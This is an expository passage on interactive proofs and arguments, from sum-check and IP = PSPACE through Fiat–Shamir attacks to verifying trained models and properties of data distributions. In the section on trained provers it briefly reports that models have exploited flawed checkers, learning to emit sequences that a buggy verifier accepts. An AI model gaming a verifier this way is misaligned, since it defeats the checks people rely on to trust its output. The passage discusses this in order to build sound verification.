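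Adi Shamir extended this to formulas that contain "for all" and "there exists". A "for all x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which can double the polynomial's degree, so a long chain of them would make the error bound useless. Shamir introduced dummy variables to keep the degree low. He announced his result on 26 December 1989, thirteen days after the result on permanents, and published it in *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992).

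IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. One half of the theorem that IP = PSPACE is easy, because a computer with that much memory can go through every possible conversation with the verifier, one at a time, and work out how well the best prover would do. The other half is surprising, because it shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

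The theorem shows that a convincing prover exists, but it doesn't provide one that anybody could run. According to Berger and colleagues, the honest prover takes 2^O(s log s) steps for a computation that needs s bits of memory. Even if s is only log n, so that the computation itself takes polynomial time, the prover takes n^O(log log n) steps, which is more than polynomial. Its messages are also coefficients of polynomials, a format that Gozon and Tian consider unnatural for a language model.

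### Making the honest prover efficient

A company that runs a computation for a client can't spend exponentially longer on the proof. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a paper from 2008, asked which computations have *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is much cheaper still. Earlier researchers had named the all-powerful prover Merlin. The new paper's subtitle was "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic. Only the honest prover is a Muggle, though: soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. (An honest prover that people can actually run could also supply example transcripts for training a model.)

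A client with polynomial time could in principle do the whole computation alone, but checking a proof takes less time. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017), a survey of the field, includes as one of its simplest examples a proof that a graph contains no *clique* of a given size, meaning a group of points that all have lines to one another. The prover can show that a clique of four exists by naming its points, and it can use sum-check to prove that there is none.

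Suppose the graph has 1,024 points, and let A(u, v) be 1 if a line joins u and v, and 0 if not. For any four points, the product of the six values of A is 1 if they form a clique and 0 otherwise. The sum of this product over all 1,024⁴ choices, about a trillion, is zero exactly when there is no clique of four. If each point's number is written in binary, A becomes a function of 20 bits. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with A at every 0/1 point. Replacing A with this polynomial turns the product into a polynomial in 40 variables, with degree at most 3 in each.

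Sum-check takes 40 rounds here, and with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 its error is at most 120/p, which is below one in 10¹⁶. The prover computes the trillion-term sum. At the end, the verifier evaluates the polynomial for A at six points, each of which takes one pass through a table of about a million entries.

### Which computations it covers

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended the idea to any computation by a circuit with few layers. The values in each layer define a polynomial, as the table of lines did. Each value of a layer's polynomial is a sum of terms that depend on the previous layer, so sum-check can reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it. The prover and verifier start with the claimed output and work back to the input, which the verifier reads once to compute the last value itself.

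The number of layers, or *depth*, largely determines the verifier's work. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes only 20 layers of additions. But if each step of a computation needs the previous step's result, the depth can be close to the number of steps, and the verifier saves nothing. The method therefore generally suits tasks that many processors could finish quickly in parallel.

The circuit also has to be regular, meaning that a program with very little memory can generate it from a short description. This is required because the verifier has no time to read the whole circuit. The verifier can read an irregular circuit in advance, but it can use the information it saves for only one proof. Reusing that information, even on a different input, would break soundness.

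In 2012, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working system based on this protocol.

*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) covered computations that take polynomial time and little memory, even if nobody knows how to run them in parallel. The protocol splits a long computation into shorter pieces, and the prover states the contents of the memory at each break. The verifier then checks all the pieces together, with much less work than checking each one separately. It asks the same questions about every piece, and the prover sends a checksum of the answers. This works only if the proof for each piece is *unambiguous*, meaning that at every step only one answer leaves the prover a real chance of success.

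The table compares these protocols for an input of length n, where s is the memory the computation uses, and S and D are the size and depth of a circuit.

| Result | What it covers | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | Polynomial memory | 2^O(s log s) | Polynomial in n and s | Polynomial in n |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | Regular circuits | Polynomial in S | n times a polynomial in D and log S | About D log S |
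| Reingold and colleagues | Polynomial time, s below √n | Polynomial in n | About n + s²n^δ | Constant for each fixed δ > 0 |

The number of rounds in the last row is constant for a fixed δ, but it can still be large. It grows exponentially with 1/δ, up to lower-order factors, so halving δ roughly squares it.

The √n limit on memory may be an artefact of the method, since Goldreich lists as an open problem whether it could rise to n. It can't rise much above n, because a verifier that runs in almost linear time can exchange only an almost linear number of bits with the prover. A computer could go through all their possible conversations with about that much memory, so any problem with such a proof can be solved within that amount. Arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power, can cover every polynomial-time computation.

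For computations that take longer than polynomial time, the honest prover's running time can at best be polynomial in that of the computation. Reingold and colleagues built interactive proofs with such provers for computations that run in time up to n^((log n)^δ), for some small δ, and use memory polynomial in n. Nearly ten years later, Berger and colleagues raised the time limit to n^O(√(log n / log log n)) by reducing the work needed to check many pieces of a computation together. Their verifier runs in polynomial time, while the earlier one ran in almost linear time.

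### Reading only part of the input

All these verifiers read the whole input at least once. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, asked what a verifier can do if it reads only a small part. Such a verifier can't guarantee that a claim is exactly true. If flipping one randomly chosen bit of a million-bit file makes a claim false, a verifier that reads 1,000 bits misses the flipped bit 99.9% of the time.

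An *interactive proof of proximity* therefore checks only that a claim is nearly true. The verifier must accept an input that has the claimed property if the prover is honest. Whatever the prover does, the verifier must reject an input that is *ε-far* from the property, meaning that more than a fraction ε of its positions would have to change for it to have the property. Each of these must happen with probability at least 2/3, which repetition can raise. The verifier may accept or reject any input that lacks the property but is not ε-far from it. With ε = 1%, for example, it may accept a million-bit file that is 5,000 bits away from having the property.

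The main theorem covers any property that a regular circuit of low depth can decide. The number of positions the verifier reads times the number of bits the prover sends is roughly n. If the two numbers are equal, each is about √n, or 1,000 for a million-bit file, ignoring lower-order factors that could be considerable at this size. A verifier that reads more positions can use a shorter proof, but it must always read at least about 1/ε positions.

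*A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) explains the construction in two stages. In the first, the parties run the protocol for low-depth circuits, which reduces the claim to an equation about the polynomial that encodes the input. The verifier would have to read the whole input to check this equation exactly. An approximate check isn't enough, because an input that is far from the property may still be very close to one that satisfies this single equation.

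The solution is to run the protocol t times in parallel, which produces t equations. A given string without the property satisfies all of them with probability at most 1/2ᵗ. If t is somewhat larger than the logarithm of the number of strings near the input, probably none of those strings satisfies them all. The input is then far from satisfying the equations, and a verifier that reads only a few positions has a chance of detecting this. In the second stage, the prover sends part of the encoded input, and the verifier compares it with positions it reads itself.

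The full protocol takes a number of rounds polynomial in log n. A simpler two-round version needs about n^(3/4) queries and about as many bits of communication, or roughly 32,000 of each for the million-bit file. Rothblum and colleagues showed that using few rounds limits the possible savings. For some properties, every two-round protocol needs at least about √n queries and bits of communication in total, and every protocol with a constant number of rounds needs some fixed power of n.

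More rounds don't remove the trade-off entirely. Under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, some low-depth properties require the number of queries times the amount of communication to be at least on the order of n. Other properties can be much easier. Rothblum and colleagues gave protocols for checking the majority value of a string and for checking whether certain well-connected graphs are *bipartite* (their points fall into two groups with no lines inside either). These protocols use provably fewer queries than any verifier would need without a prover.

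## From 1988: Protocols sound only against provers of limited computing power

An interactive proof remains sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Real provers have limited computing power, and a verifier willing to rely on that limit can get proofs that are much shorter or reveal less. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) described protocols of this kind in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) explained why they called them *arguments* and objected strongly to the rival name "pseudo-proof". They defined an argument as a protocol in which the verifier's confidence ultimately rests on an assumption. The assumption can be about physics or about two provers being unable to communicate, but usually it is that the prover cannot solve some computational problem quickly enough.

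### Locked boxes

Many arguments use a *commitment*, in which the prover fixes a value but keeps it hidden until revealing it later. Gozon and Tian illustrate commitments with a *zero-knowledge* protocol, from which the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

The prover claims that it can colour a graph's points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, it shuffles the three colours and commits to the colours of all the points without revealing them. The verifier picks a line at random, the prover reveals the colours at its two ends, and the verifier rejects if they match. An honest prover reveals only two different random colours, which the verifier could have made up itself. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line has the same colour at both ends. In a graph with 100 lines, the verifier therefore has at least a 1% chance of catching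 a false claim in each round, and the chance that the claim survives 1,500 rounds is below one in a million.

Whether this protocol is a proof or an argument depends on how the prover implements the boxes. If the prover encrypts each colour so that the result can decrypt to only one value, then even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change a colour afterwards, and the protocol is a proof. But a verifier with enough time could break the encryption and read the colouring.

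Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, whose own protocol dealt with logical formulas, also considered boxes with the opposite strength. In a toy version, the verifier gives the prover the number 13. To commit to colour c, which is 0, 1 or 2, the prover picks a random r from 0 to 10 and sends 2ʳ × 13ᶜ modulo 23. With c = 0 and r = 9, it sends 6. The other two colours can also produce 6, since 2² × 13 and 2⁶ × 13² both equal 6 modulo 23, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the colour from the 6.

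For the same reason, a prover that knows that 13 is 2⁷ modulo 23 can open the 6 as any colour, and so can pass every round with a graph that has no valid colouring. The exponent 7 is easy to find because the numbers are small. Soundness depends on using numbers of many hundreds of digits, for which nobody knows how to find the exponent in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Other versions rely on the difficulty of factoring, so a fast factoring method would let a prover cheat, but only if it worked while the protocol was running. Brassard and Crépeau point out that a method that took a few months on a Cray supercomputer would be no real threat to such an argument. The same method could be disastrous for the encrypted boxes, because the verifier can keep a record of the conversation and work on it for as long as necessary.

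Interactive proofs probably cannot offer the perfect secrecy that these boxes do. If an NP-complete problem, such as three-colouring, had a perfect zero-knowledge proof, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### Kilian's short arguments

In 1992 Joe Kilian used commitments to shorten the conversation. He started from the *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), a written proof in a highly redundant format. A prover can rewrite an ordinary proof, such as a record of every step of a computation, as a somewhat longer PCP. A verifier can then check the PCP by reading a few random positions. If the claim is false, any text offered as a PCP fails the check with at least some fixed probability, say 1/2.

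This only works if the text exists before the prover learns which positions the verifier will read. If the prover answers questions about a text nobody else has seen, it can invent answers that pass. Sending the whole text would prevent this, but the verifier would then have to receive all of it.

Kilian's solution was to commit to the text with a *hash tree*. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short string, say 32 bytes. The prover hashes the symbols of the text in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left, the *root*. The protocol has four messages:

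1. The verifier chooses a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes the PCP, builds the tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends the random positions it wants to read.
4. The prover sends the symbols at those positions, along with the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root. The verifier recomputes each path, checks that it ends at the root, and then runs the PCP check on the symbols.

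A PCP of 2³⁰ bits takes up about 134 megabytes. Each path to the root needs at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes in total. If one check reads 10 positions and misses a false proof at most half the time, 20 checks will all miss it less than once in a million times. Those 20 checks need 200 paths, which take up about 192 kilobytes. Doubling the length of the PCP adds one hash to each path, or about 6 kilobytes in all.

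Soundness depends on the prover being unable to find a *collision*, two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions exist because there are more possible inputs than 32-byte strings. A prover with unlimited computing power could therefore find one and give different answers from the same root.

A limited prover can't cheat, because a prover that often got a false claim accepted could be used to find collisions. This would involve running it many times from the same root, asking for different positions each time, and recording the answers. If the prover ever gives two different symbols for one position, the two paths contain a collision. If it never does, its answers form one fixed text that passes the PCP check more often than is possible for a false claim.

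In return for this assumption, the amount of communication grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, for every claim that has a written proof of polynomial length. A protocol that saved this much and was sound against every prover would have consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Unlike the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, Kilian's argument also saves the verifier work when each step of a computation needs the previous step's result, because the record of the steps is itself a written proof. The honest prover does more work than the computation alone requires, since it must also write the PCP and hash all of it.

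### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

Kilian's verifier has to be present to choose the positions. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had already proposed in 1986 that the prover could compute the verifier's random choices itself, by hashing what it has sent so far. In Kilian's protocol, the prover would hash the root to determine the positions. In sum-check, it would hash the claim and its first polynomial to get the first random number. The prover then has a file that anyone can check at any time.

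The method works only for public-coin protocols, which rules out the one for telling two graphs apart.

It also gives a cheating prover more attempts. A prover that faces a live verifier has to send its false polynomial before it knows which number the verifier will pick. With a hash function, it can try one false polynomial after another in private until the hash is a number that lets the lie pass. In the earlier sum-check example modulo 97, about a hundred attempts would be enough. With the larger prime, a lie succeeds at most about once in a billion billion attempts. But the computers that mine Bitcoin compute far more hashes than that every second, so a proof of this kind needs a much smaller chance of error.

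Even then, the security proof has a gap. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat–Shamir method is secure if the hash function behaves like a truly random one, but any real hash function is a short public program. In the early 2000s, researchers deliberately designed protocols that became unsound with every real hash function. "Nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way," the cryptographer Ran Canetti said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), and programmers kept using the method.

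### The attack of 2025

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a deployed system that combined the Fiat–Shamir method with the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Blockchains use related systems to check work done by outside computers, so a forged proof could let an attacker steal money.

In such a system, the prover first hashes the program whose output it wants to prove, and derives the verifier's random challenges from further hashes. The three researchers wrote a program that takes its own hash as a secret input. With that hash, the program can compute the challenges and arrange its internal values to pass the checks at exactly the points the challenges select. This wouldn't work if a live verifier drew the challenges at random, because the program would be fixed before anyone knew them.

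They also showed how to hide such a program inside any other. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a homework-grading program, altered so that it gives the same grades as the original but lets a student with wrong answers "prove" that the grade was "correct". Changing the hash function doesn't help, because an attacker can adapt the attack to any hash function.

The interactive protocol is as sound as before, because its soundness doesn't depend on a hash function. The attack doesn't find collisions, so it doesn't affect Kilian's four-message argument. The attacker also needs some influence over the program, so a verifier that accepts only programs from a trusted source is safe from this particular attack.

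Polyhedra, the company behind the system, quickly patched it with a change that the researchers had suggested. A month later, *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) proposed another change. Both require the program to be less complex than the hash function, so that it cannot compute the challenges. That limit may be too strict for some applications, and Rothblum warned that other attacks might still work.

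Cryptographers disagree about how dangerous this is. Justin Thaler worries more about ordinary bugs in implementations, and a security audit of another deployed system supports his concern. It found a verifier that computed its last challenge without using part of the proof, which would have let a malicious prover forge proofs. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considered the new attack "still highly contrived", though he thought it ruled out any general proof that the method is secure. Canetti took the attack more seriously, noting that programmers often modify code to run on different systems and that an attacker could slip in a malicious change that nobody spots.

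A later result favours Canetti's view. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the equations that the prover claims to satisfy. These systems include variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. In practice, an adversary often writes the program. A simple remedy is to derive the first challenge from the finished equations instead of from the program. Fenzi proved that this makes the system as sound as the underlying system for equations not generated by a program. The proof leaves open whether the underlying system is sound with a real hash function.

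The method is still in use. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification from August, sets out how to encode the prover's messages for hashing and how to turn the hash into challenges. A common specification might prevent some of the bugs that worry Thaler.

### Which provers a trained model can be

A trained model does a limited amount of computing for each word it writes, so it is an efficient prover. Its user therefore does not need soundness against every prover. An argument is enough if its assumption holds for all the computing power the model can use.

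This includes the computing used in training, which could in principle leave a collision for a well-known hash function stored in the weights. Kilian's verifier guards against stored collisions by choosing the hash function only when the protocol starts. For a good 32-byte hash function, the best general method of finding a collision takes about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, which is about 30 billion times as many as the operations in a training run of 10²⁸. But the assumption has to hold for every algorithm that runs in the available time, including those nobody has thought of yet. If a model discovered a much faster method, the argument would no longer be sound against it.

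A far weaker guarantee covers only the provers that a particular training run produces. Suppose developers test a verifier on 10,000 false claims from their current model, and it accepts none. They can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about three in 10,000 of that model's false claims. But the verifier might have a bug that makes it accept any proof ending in a certain sequence of symbols. If the model has never written that sequence, the test misses the bug. If training then continues and rewards accepted proofs, writing the sequence once by chance is enough for the model to start writing it more often. Developers have seen models exploit flawed checkers in this way.

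The test is just as uninformative about a larger replacement model, or about the same model when a user prompts it to cheat. If the verifier is sound against every efficient prover, retraining can change how often the model proves its correct answers, but false claims still pass no more often than the soundness error allows. Gozon and Tian aim for this when they pair a trained prover with a verifier that a person writes as ordinary code and proves sound by hand.

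For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of checking whether code meets a specification written in everyday language. They propose to train the verifier as well, through interaction with one or more trained provers. They want to minimise the verifier's worst-case error, but machine learning usually minimises the average error.

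In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues introduced games between a prover and a verifier, hoping that the games' equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, would be valid proof systems. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that this can fail when the prover sends a single message and the players may use a wider range of strategies than Anil and colleagues allowed. They constructed a game that has a valid proof system, but in which reaching an equilibrium with the verifier moving first is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. Because even ideal training may therefore not produce a valid proof system, they proposed a new protocol that allows several rounds of questions.

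Training a verifier against hostile provers seems to help. In experiments by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues in 2024, the verifier became more robust to adversarial attacks as training went on, though results like these cover only the attacks that someone tried.

### Proving that a model ran

A provider that sells access to a model may want to prove, without revealing the weights, that it ran the promised model. Zero-knowledge protocols suit this purpose. Gozon and Tian explain that if one-way functions exist (ones that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a prover can show that a public program produces a stated output from hidden values without revealing those values.

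For a language model, the hidden values are the weights, and the public program is the model's architecture applied to the user's prompt. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once, then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. If the provider secretly switched to a smaller model, it would have to prove a false claim.

As with any proof of execution, the answer may still be wrong. An auditor could test the committed weights, which would connect the published test score to the model that users get. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so unless the protocol also controls the random numbers, a provider can run the model repeatedly and prove only the answer it likes best. A provider that supplies the program as well as the weights may also be able to use an attack like the one from 2025.

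Proving still takes much longer than running the model. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. A modern graphics processor can do the same run in about a second. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, in under 25 seconds.

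To reduce the computation spent on proofs, a provider could prove a random sample of its answers instead of every one. It would first commit to the model and all its answers, and the client would then choose which answers it has to prove. If the client picks each answer with a probability of 1%, a provider that used a smaller model for 500 answers would have about a 0.7% chance of escaping detection. A provider that did so for only one answer would escape 99% of the time.

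## 2018 to 2026: Verifying properties of a data distribution

A proof that a provider ran the promised model gives a user no information about the model's training data. A buyer with only a few hundred of a supplier's medical records can't tell without help whether the full set covers 50,000 diagnoses. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017), presented at a conference in January 2018, examines how much an untrusted prover can help.

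The distribution D gives a probability to each of k elements, such as k possible diagnoses. The verifier doesn't know D but can draw independent samples from it. The prover knows D and claims that it has some property, such as an entropy of at least 12 bits. Samples can't confirm such a claim exactly, so the verifier only has to reject distributions that are far from having the property, as in the proofs of proximity for long files.

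The usual measure of "far" is *total variation distance*. For two distributions p and q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set S of elements:

d(p, q) = max over S of (p(S) − q(S)) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. If p and q are equally likely to have produced a single sample, the best guess about which one did is right with probability (1 + d(p, q))/2, which is 55% for the two coins.

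D is ε-far from a property if its distance from every distribution with that property is at least ε. Completeness must hold for every D that has the property, and soundness for every D that is ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. The main measure of a protocol's efficiency is the number of samples the verifier draws. Other measures are the number of bits the parties exchange, the number of rounds, and the time (and sometimes the samples) each party needs.

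Without a prover, about k/ε² samples are enough to test any property. For a fixed ε, estimating the entropy, the distance from uniform or the *support size* (the number of elements with nonzero probability) takes on the order of k/log k samples, while testing whether D is uniform takes only about √k.

### Why a full description is not enough

A prover could send a complete description of D. A sample from D doesn't reveal its own probability, so the verifier can't check the description at a few random positions, as it could with a file. It has to judge whether the samples as a whole fit the description, which takes up to about √k/ε² samples. Chiesa and Gur turned this into a one-message proof for any property, but the message is about k log k bits long.

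Some claims are easier to check, such as the claim that at most half of the k elements ever occur. The prover lists the elements that occur, and the verifier rejects if it draws an element that isn't on the list. If D is 5%-far from the property, at least 5% of the probability lies outside any such list, so a verifier that draws 60 samples accepts less than 5% of the time. For k = 1,000,000, the list is about 1.25 megabytes.

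No proof can make uniformity easier to check. Suppose the distribution D is uniform either on all of a million elements or on a random half of them. A verifier that draws 100 samples will see no repeats 99.5% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. When nothing repeats, the samples are 100 different random elements in both cases. Repeats become common only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of elements, here 1,000.

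Suppose an interactive protocol could verify uniformity with 100 samples. Its honest prover only ever has to defend one distribution, which the verifier knows as well as the prover does. The verifier could therefore answer its own questions as the honest prover would. If D is uniform, completeness ensures that the verifier accepts. If D is far from uniform, soundness ensures that it rejects, because a cheating prover could also have answered this way. The verifier would then have tested uniformity without a prover, using only 100 samples, which is impossible.

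The imitation may take a great deal of computing, but the lower bound applies only to the number of samples. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that the bound also holds with several provers who all know D. A similar lower bound, of order √d, applies to verifying a learned hypothesis.

### What a secret coin adds

The imitation works because only one distribution has the property. When many do, the honest prover's answers can depend on which one D is, and the verifier doesn't know this.

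Chiesa and Gur give the example of verifying that no two neighbouring elements both occur in D. The verifier draws a sample from D and tosses a secret coin to decide whether to keep it or replace it with the next element. It sends the result to the prover, which has to name the original sample. If only even numbers occur in D, a 7 must have started as a 6. If 6 and 7 are equally common, a 7 is as likely to be an unchanged 7 as a shifted 6, so the prover can only guess. The protocol for telling two graphs apart uses the same idea.

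For a fixed ε, this takes a constant number of samples and about log k bits of communication, while a verifier without a prover needs on the order of √k samples, up to logarithmic factors. The coin has to stay secret. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages don't depend on its samples, so a verifier working alone could try every possible conversation on a single set of samples. Chiesa and Gur used this to prove that in such protocols, the number of samples times the number of bits exchanged is at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion of private coins into public ones therefore has no efficient counterpart here.

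### Verifying a histogram

Relabeling the elements of a distribution doesn't change its entropy or support size. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, gave a two-message proof for every such *label-invariant* property. For a distribution over k elements, the number of samples, the communication and, under a mild condition on the property, the verifier's time are all √k up to logarithmic factors. But the honest prover needed at least about k^(log k) steps, which is over 10⁸⁰ for a million elements.

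*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) reduced the prover's running time and number of samples to about k, up to logarithmic factors. For entropy, support size and distance from uniform, this is close to the time and samples needed to compute the answer without proving it.

A label-invariant property depends only on how many elements have each probability. The protocol groups elements with nearly equal probabilities into buckets, and the verifier's aim is a reliable histogram of these buckets. It proceeds roughly as follows:

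1. The verifier estimates the probabilities of the common elements itself. An element with a probability well above 1/√k turns up several times in a sample of about √k, so the verifier needs help only with the rarer ones.
2. The verifier then makes a list of somewhat more than √k elements. For each entry, it tosses a secret coin and draws the element either from D or uniformly from all k elements. It sends the list to the prover without the coins.
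3. The prover labels each element on the list with its approximate probability under D.
4. The verifier uses its coins to separate the two kinds of draws again and checks the labels. Among the uniform draws, the share with a given label shows how many elements are in that bucket. Among the draws from D, it shows the bucket's total probability. A label of 2/k, for instance, should be twice as common among the draws from D.

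Mixing the draws prevents the prover from tailoring its labels to each kind. Suppose D is uniform on all k elements, but the prover claims it is uniform on only half of them. If the prover could see the coins, it would label every draw from D and half of the uniform draws with 2/k, and the rest with 0. But both kinds of draws have the same distribution, so the prover cannot infer the coins from the list. Whatever it does, the label 2/k will be about equally common in both groups, and the verifier will detect the false claim.

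A prover can still pass this check with the opposite lie, labeling every element 1/k when D is uniform on only half of them. The label then makes up 100% of both groups, as it would if D were uniform on all k elements. The protocol therefore also counts *collisions*, pairs of draws that produced the same element. In 10,000 draws from a uniform distribution on a million elements, one expects about 50 collisions, or about 100 if D covers only half of the elements. A verifier with far fewer than √k draws would see almost no collisions.

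The verifier can calculate the entropy or any other label-invariant quantity from the verified histogram. The number of samples is close to the minimum possible, because the two distributions in this example also differ in entropy, support size and distance from uniform.

For claims about support size, Herman and Rothblum also assume that every element that occurs has a probability of at least 1/k, as is standard for this problem. Without this assumption, a supplier with only ten diagnoses could add 49,990 others so rare that no buyer would ever see them, and the distribution would barely change.

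*Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives a protocol that needs no secret coins but uses about k^(2/3) samples and bits of communication. Whether public-coin protocols require more than √k samples is an open problem.

### Properties that depend on the labels

A claim that one diagnosis becomes more common with age depends on which probability belongs to which element, so a histogram isn't enough to check it. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gives an argument for verifying such claims. A property is "reasonable" if a computer can decide it in polynomial time from a full description of D. Like Kilian's, the argument is sound as long as the prover can't find two inputs with the same hash.

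The benefit is also similar, since the prover no longer has to send a message as long as the description of D. The protocol has four messages, and the verifier's sample size, running time and communication are all about √k. In a later version by Herman and Rothblum, the honest prover has only samples from D, as a real data company would.

They also found proofs that are sound against every prover for properties that a regular circuit of low depth can decide from the description. The reduction in the verifier's resources is much smaller, though, because they grow as k^(1−α) for some constant α > 0, plus the depth of the circuit.

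### Other ways to read the data

All of these protocols need about √k samples or more. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by giving the verifier more control over its samples. With a *conditional oracle*, the verifier names a set of elements and receives a sample from D restricted to that set. For example, if D covers only a random half of the elements, about half of all pairs contain one element that occurs and one that never does, and a few samples from such a pair will reveal this. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026), this kind of access can reduce the number of samples to a power of log k. But the verifier has to trust whoever supplies the restricted samples.

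In 2025 Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum compared properties of distributions with *location-invariant* properties of functions, which still hold when the function's values are rearranged. A file can be seen as a function from positions to records, and a property such as "every code occurs equally often" is location-invariant. Without a prover, choosing which positions to read is hardly better than reading random ones, so testing the file is much like testing a distribution.

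With a prover's help, a verifier that can look up chosen positions in a file can need far less data than one that only sees random samples. Suppose a file has a million positions and the prover claims that each of a million codes occurs exactly once. The verifier picks a random code, the prover names its position, and the verifier looks there. If 5% of the codes are missing, the verifier will detect the false claim more than 95% of the time with 60 such questions. A verifier that could only draw random samples of the file's contents would need about 1,000, because the simulation argument applies.

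### Verifying that data are not uniform

A data buyer usually has no conditional oracle and often has fewer than √k samples. Canonne and colleagues question how every potential customer could already have a considerable amount of the data they are thinking of buying. A seller who gave each of them a large sample in advance would give away much of what it wants to sell.

They also doubt that a buyer would want a proof of uniformity, since anyone can generate uniform noise. A buyer is more likely to want evidence that the data have some structure. In their protocol the prover claims that D is *far* from uniform:

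1. The verifier tosses a secret coin. On heads it draws an element from D, and on tails it draws one uniformly from all k elements.
2. It sends the element to the prover.
3. The prover guesses the coin, and the verifier accepts if the guess is right.

The honest prover guesses heads if the element is at least as likely under D as under the uniform distribution. Suppose D is uniform on half of a domain of a million elements, so its distance from uniform is 0.5. After heads, the element always belongs to D's half and the guess is always right. After tails, the guess is right only if the element falls outside that half, which happens 50% of the time. Overall, the prover is right 75% of the time.

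If D is uniform, the element contains no information about the coin, and any prover is right exactly half the time. For any D, a deterministic prover guesses heads on some set S of elements and tails on the rest. It is right with probability ½(1 + D(S) − U(S)), where U is the uniform distribution, and this is at most (1 + d(D, U))/2. A prover that guesses partly at random is choosing among such rules at random, so it can't exceed this bound either. If D is within 0.1 of uniform, then, no prover is right more than 55% of the time.

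The verifier can tell the two cases apart by playing repeatedly. If it plays 100 rounds, one after another, and accepts when at least 63 guesses are right, an honest prover with the half-sized D fails less than 1% of the time, and a prover with a uniform D succeeds less than 1% of the time. The verifier draws at most 100 samples from D, regardless of the size of k.

Exchanging the true and false cases makes no difference to a verifier working alone, because it can run the same test and reverse the verdict. It does make a difference when there is a prover, because the prover tries to get its claim accepted whether or not the claim is true. The verifier can imitate the honest prover when the claim is that D is uniform, but not when the claim is that D is far from uniform, because the honest prover's guesses then depend on which elements D favours. If D is uniform on half of a million elements,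 the number of possible halves has about 301,000 digits, and the verifier would need to know which one is right. The simulation argument therefore fails for this claim.

Herman and Rothblum's protocol has the same asymmetry. The verifier can compare labels to catch a prover that falsely claims structure, but it needs collisions to catch one that hides structure.

The table compares the number of samples for k = 1,000,000. It leaves out constants, the dependence on ε, and all logarithmic factors except the one in k/log k.

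| Claim | Verifier alone | Verifier with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| D has a stated entropy, with secret coins | k/log k, or 72,000 | √k, or 1,000 |
| D has a stated entropy, with public coins | k/log k, or 72,000 | k^(2/3), or 10,000 |
| D is uniform, as opposed to far from it | √k, or 1,000 | √k, or 1,000 |
| D is far from uniform, as opposed to close to it | k/log k, or 72,000 | A constant |

### What farness is worth to a buyer

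Distance from uniform is weak evidence of quality, because a file that repeats one record a million times is about as far from uniform as possible. Canonne and colleagues therefore extended the protocol to more specific claims.

One property a prover can demonstrate is that two features of the data are related. The verifier draws two records, say (age 70, arthritis) and (age 8, measles), and sends the prover either a real age-diagnosis pair or one that combines the age from the first record with the diagnosis from the second. The prover guesses which kind it received. If age and diagnosis are independent, both kinds of pairs have the same distribution, so the prover can do no better than chance. If they are related, real pairs tend to look different, so the prover can do better. Each round uses two samples.

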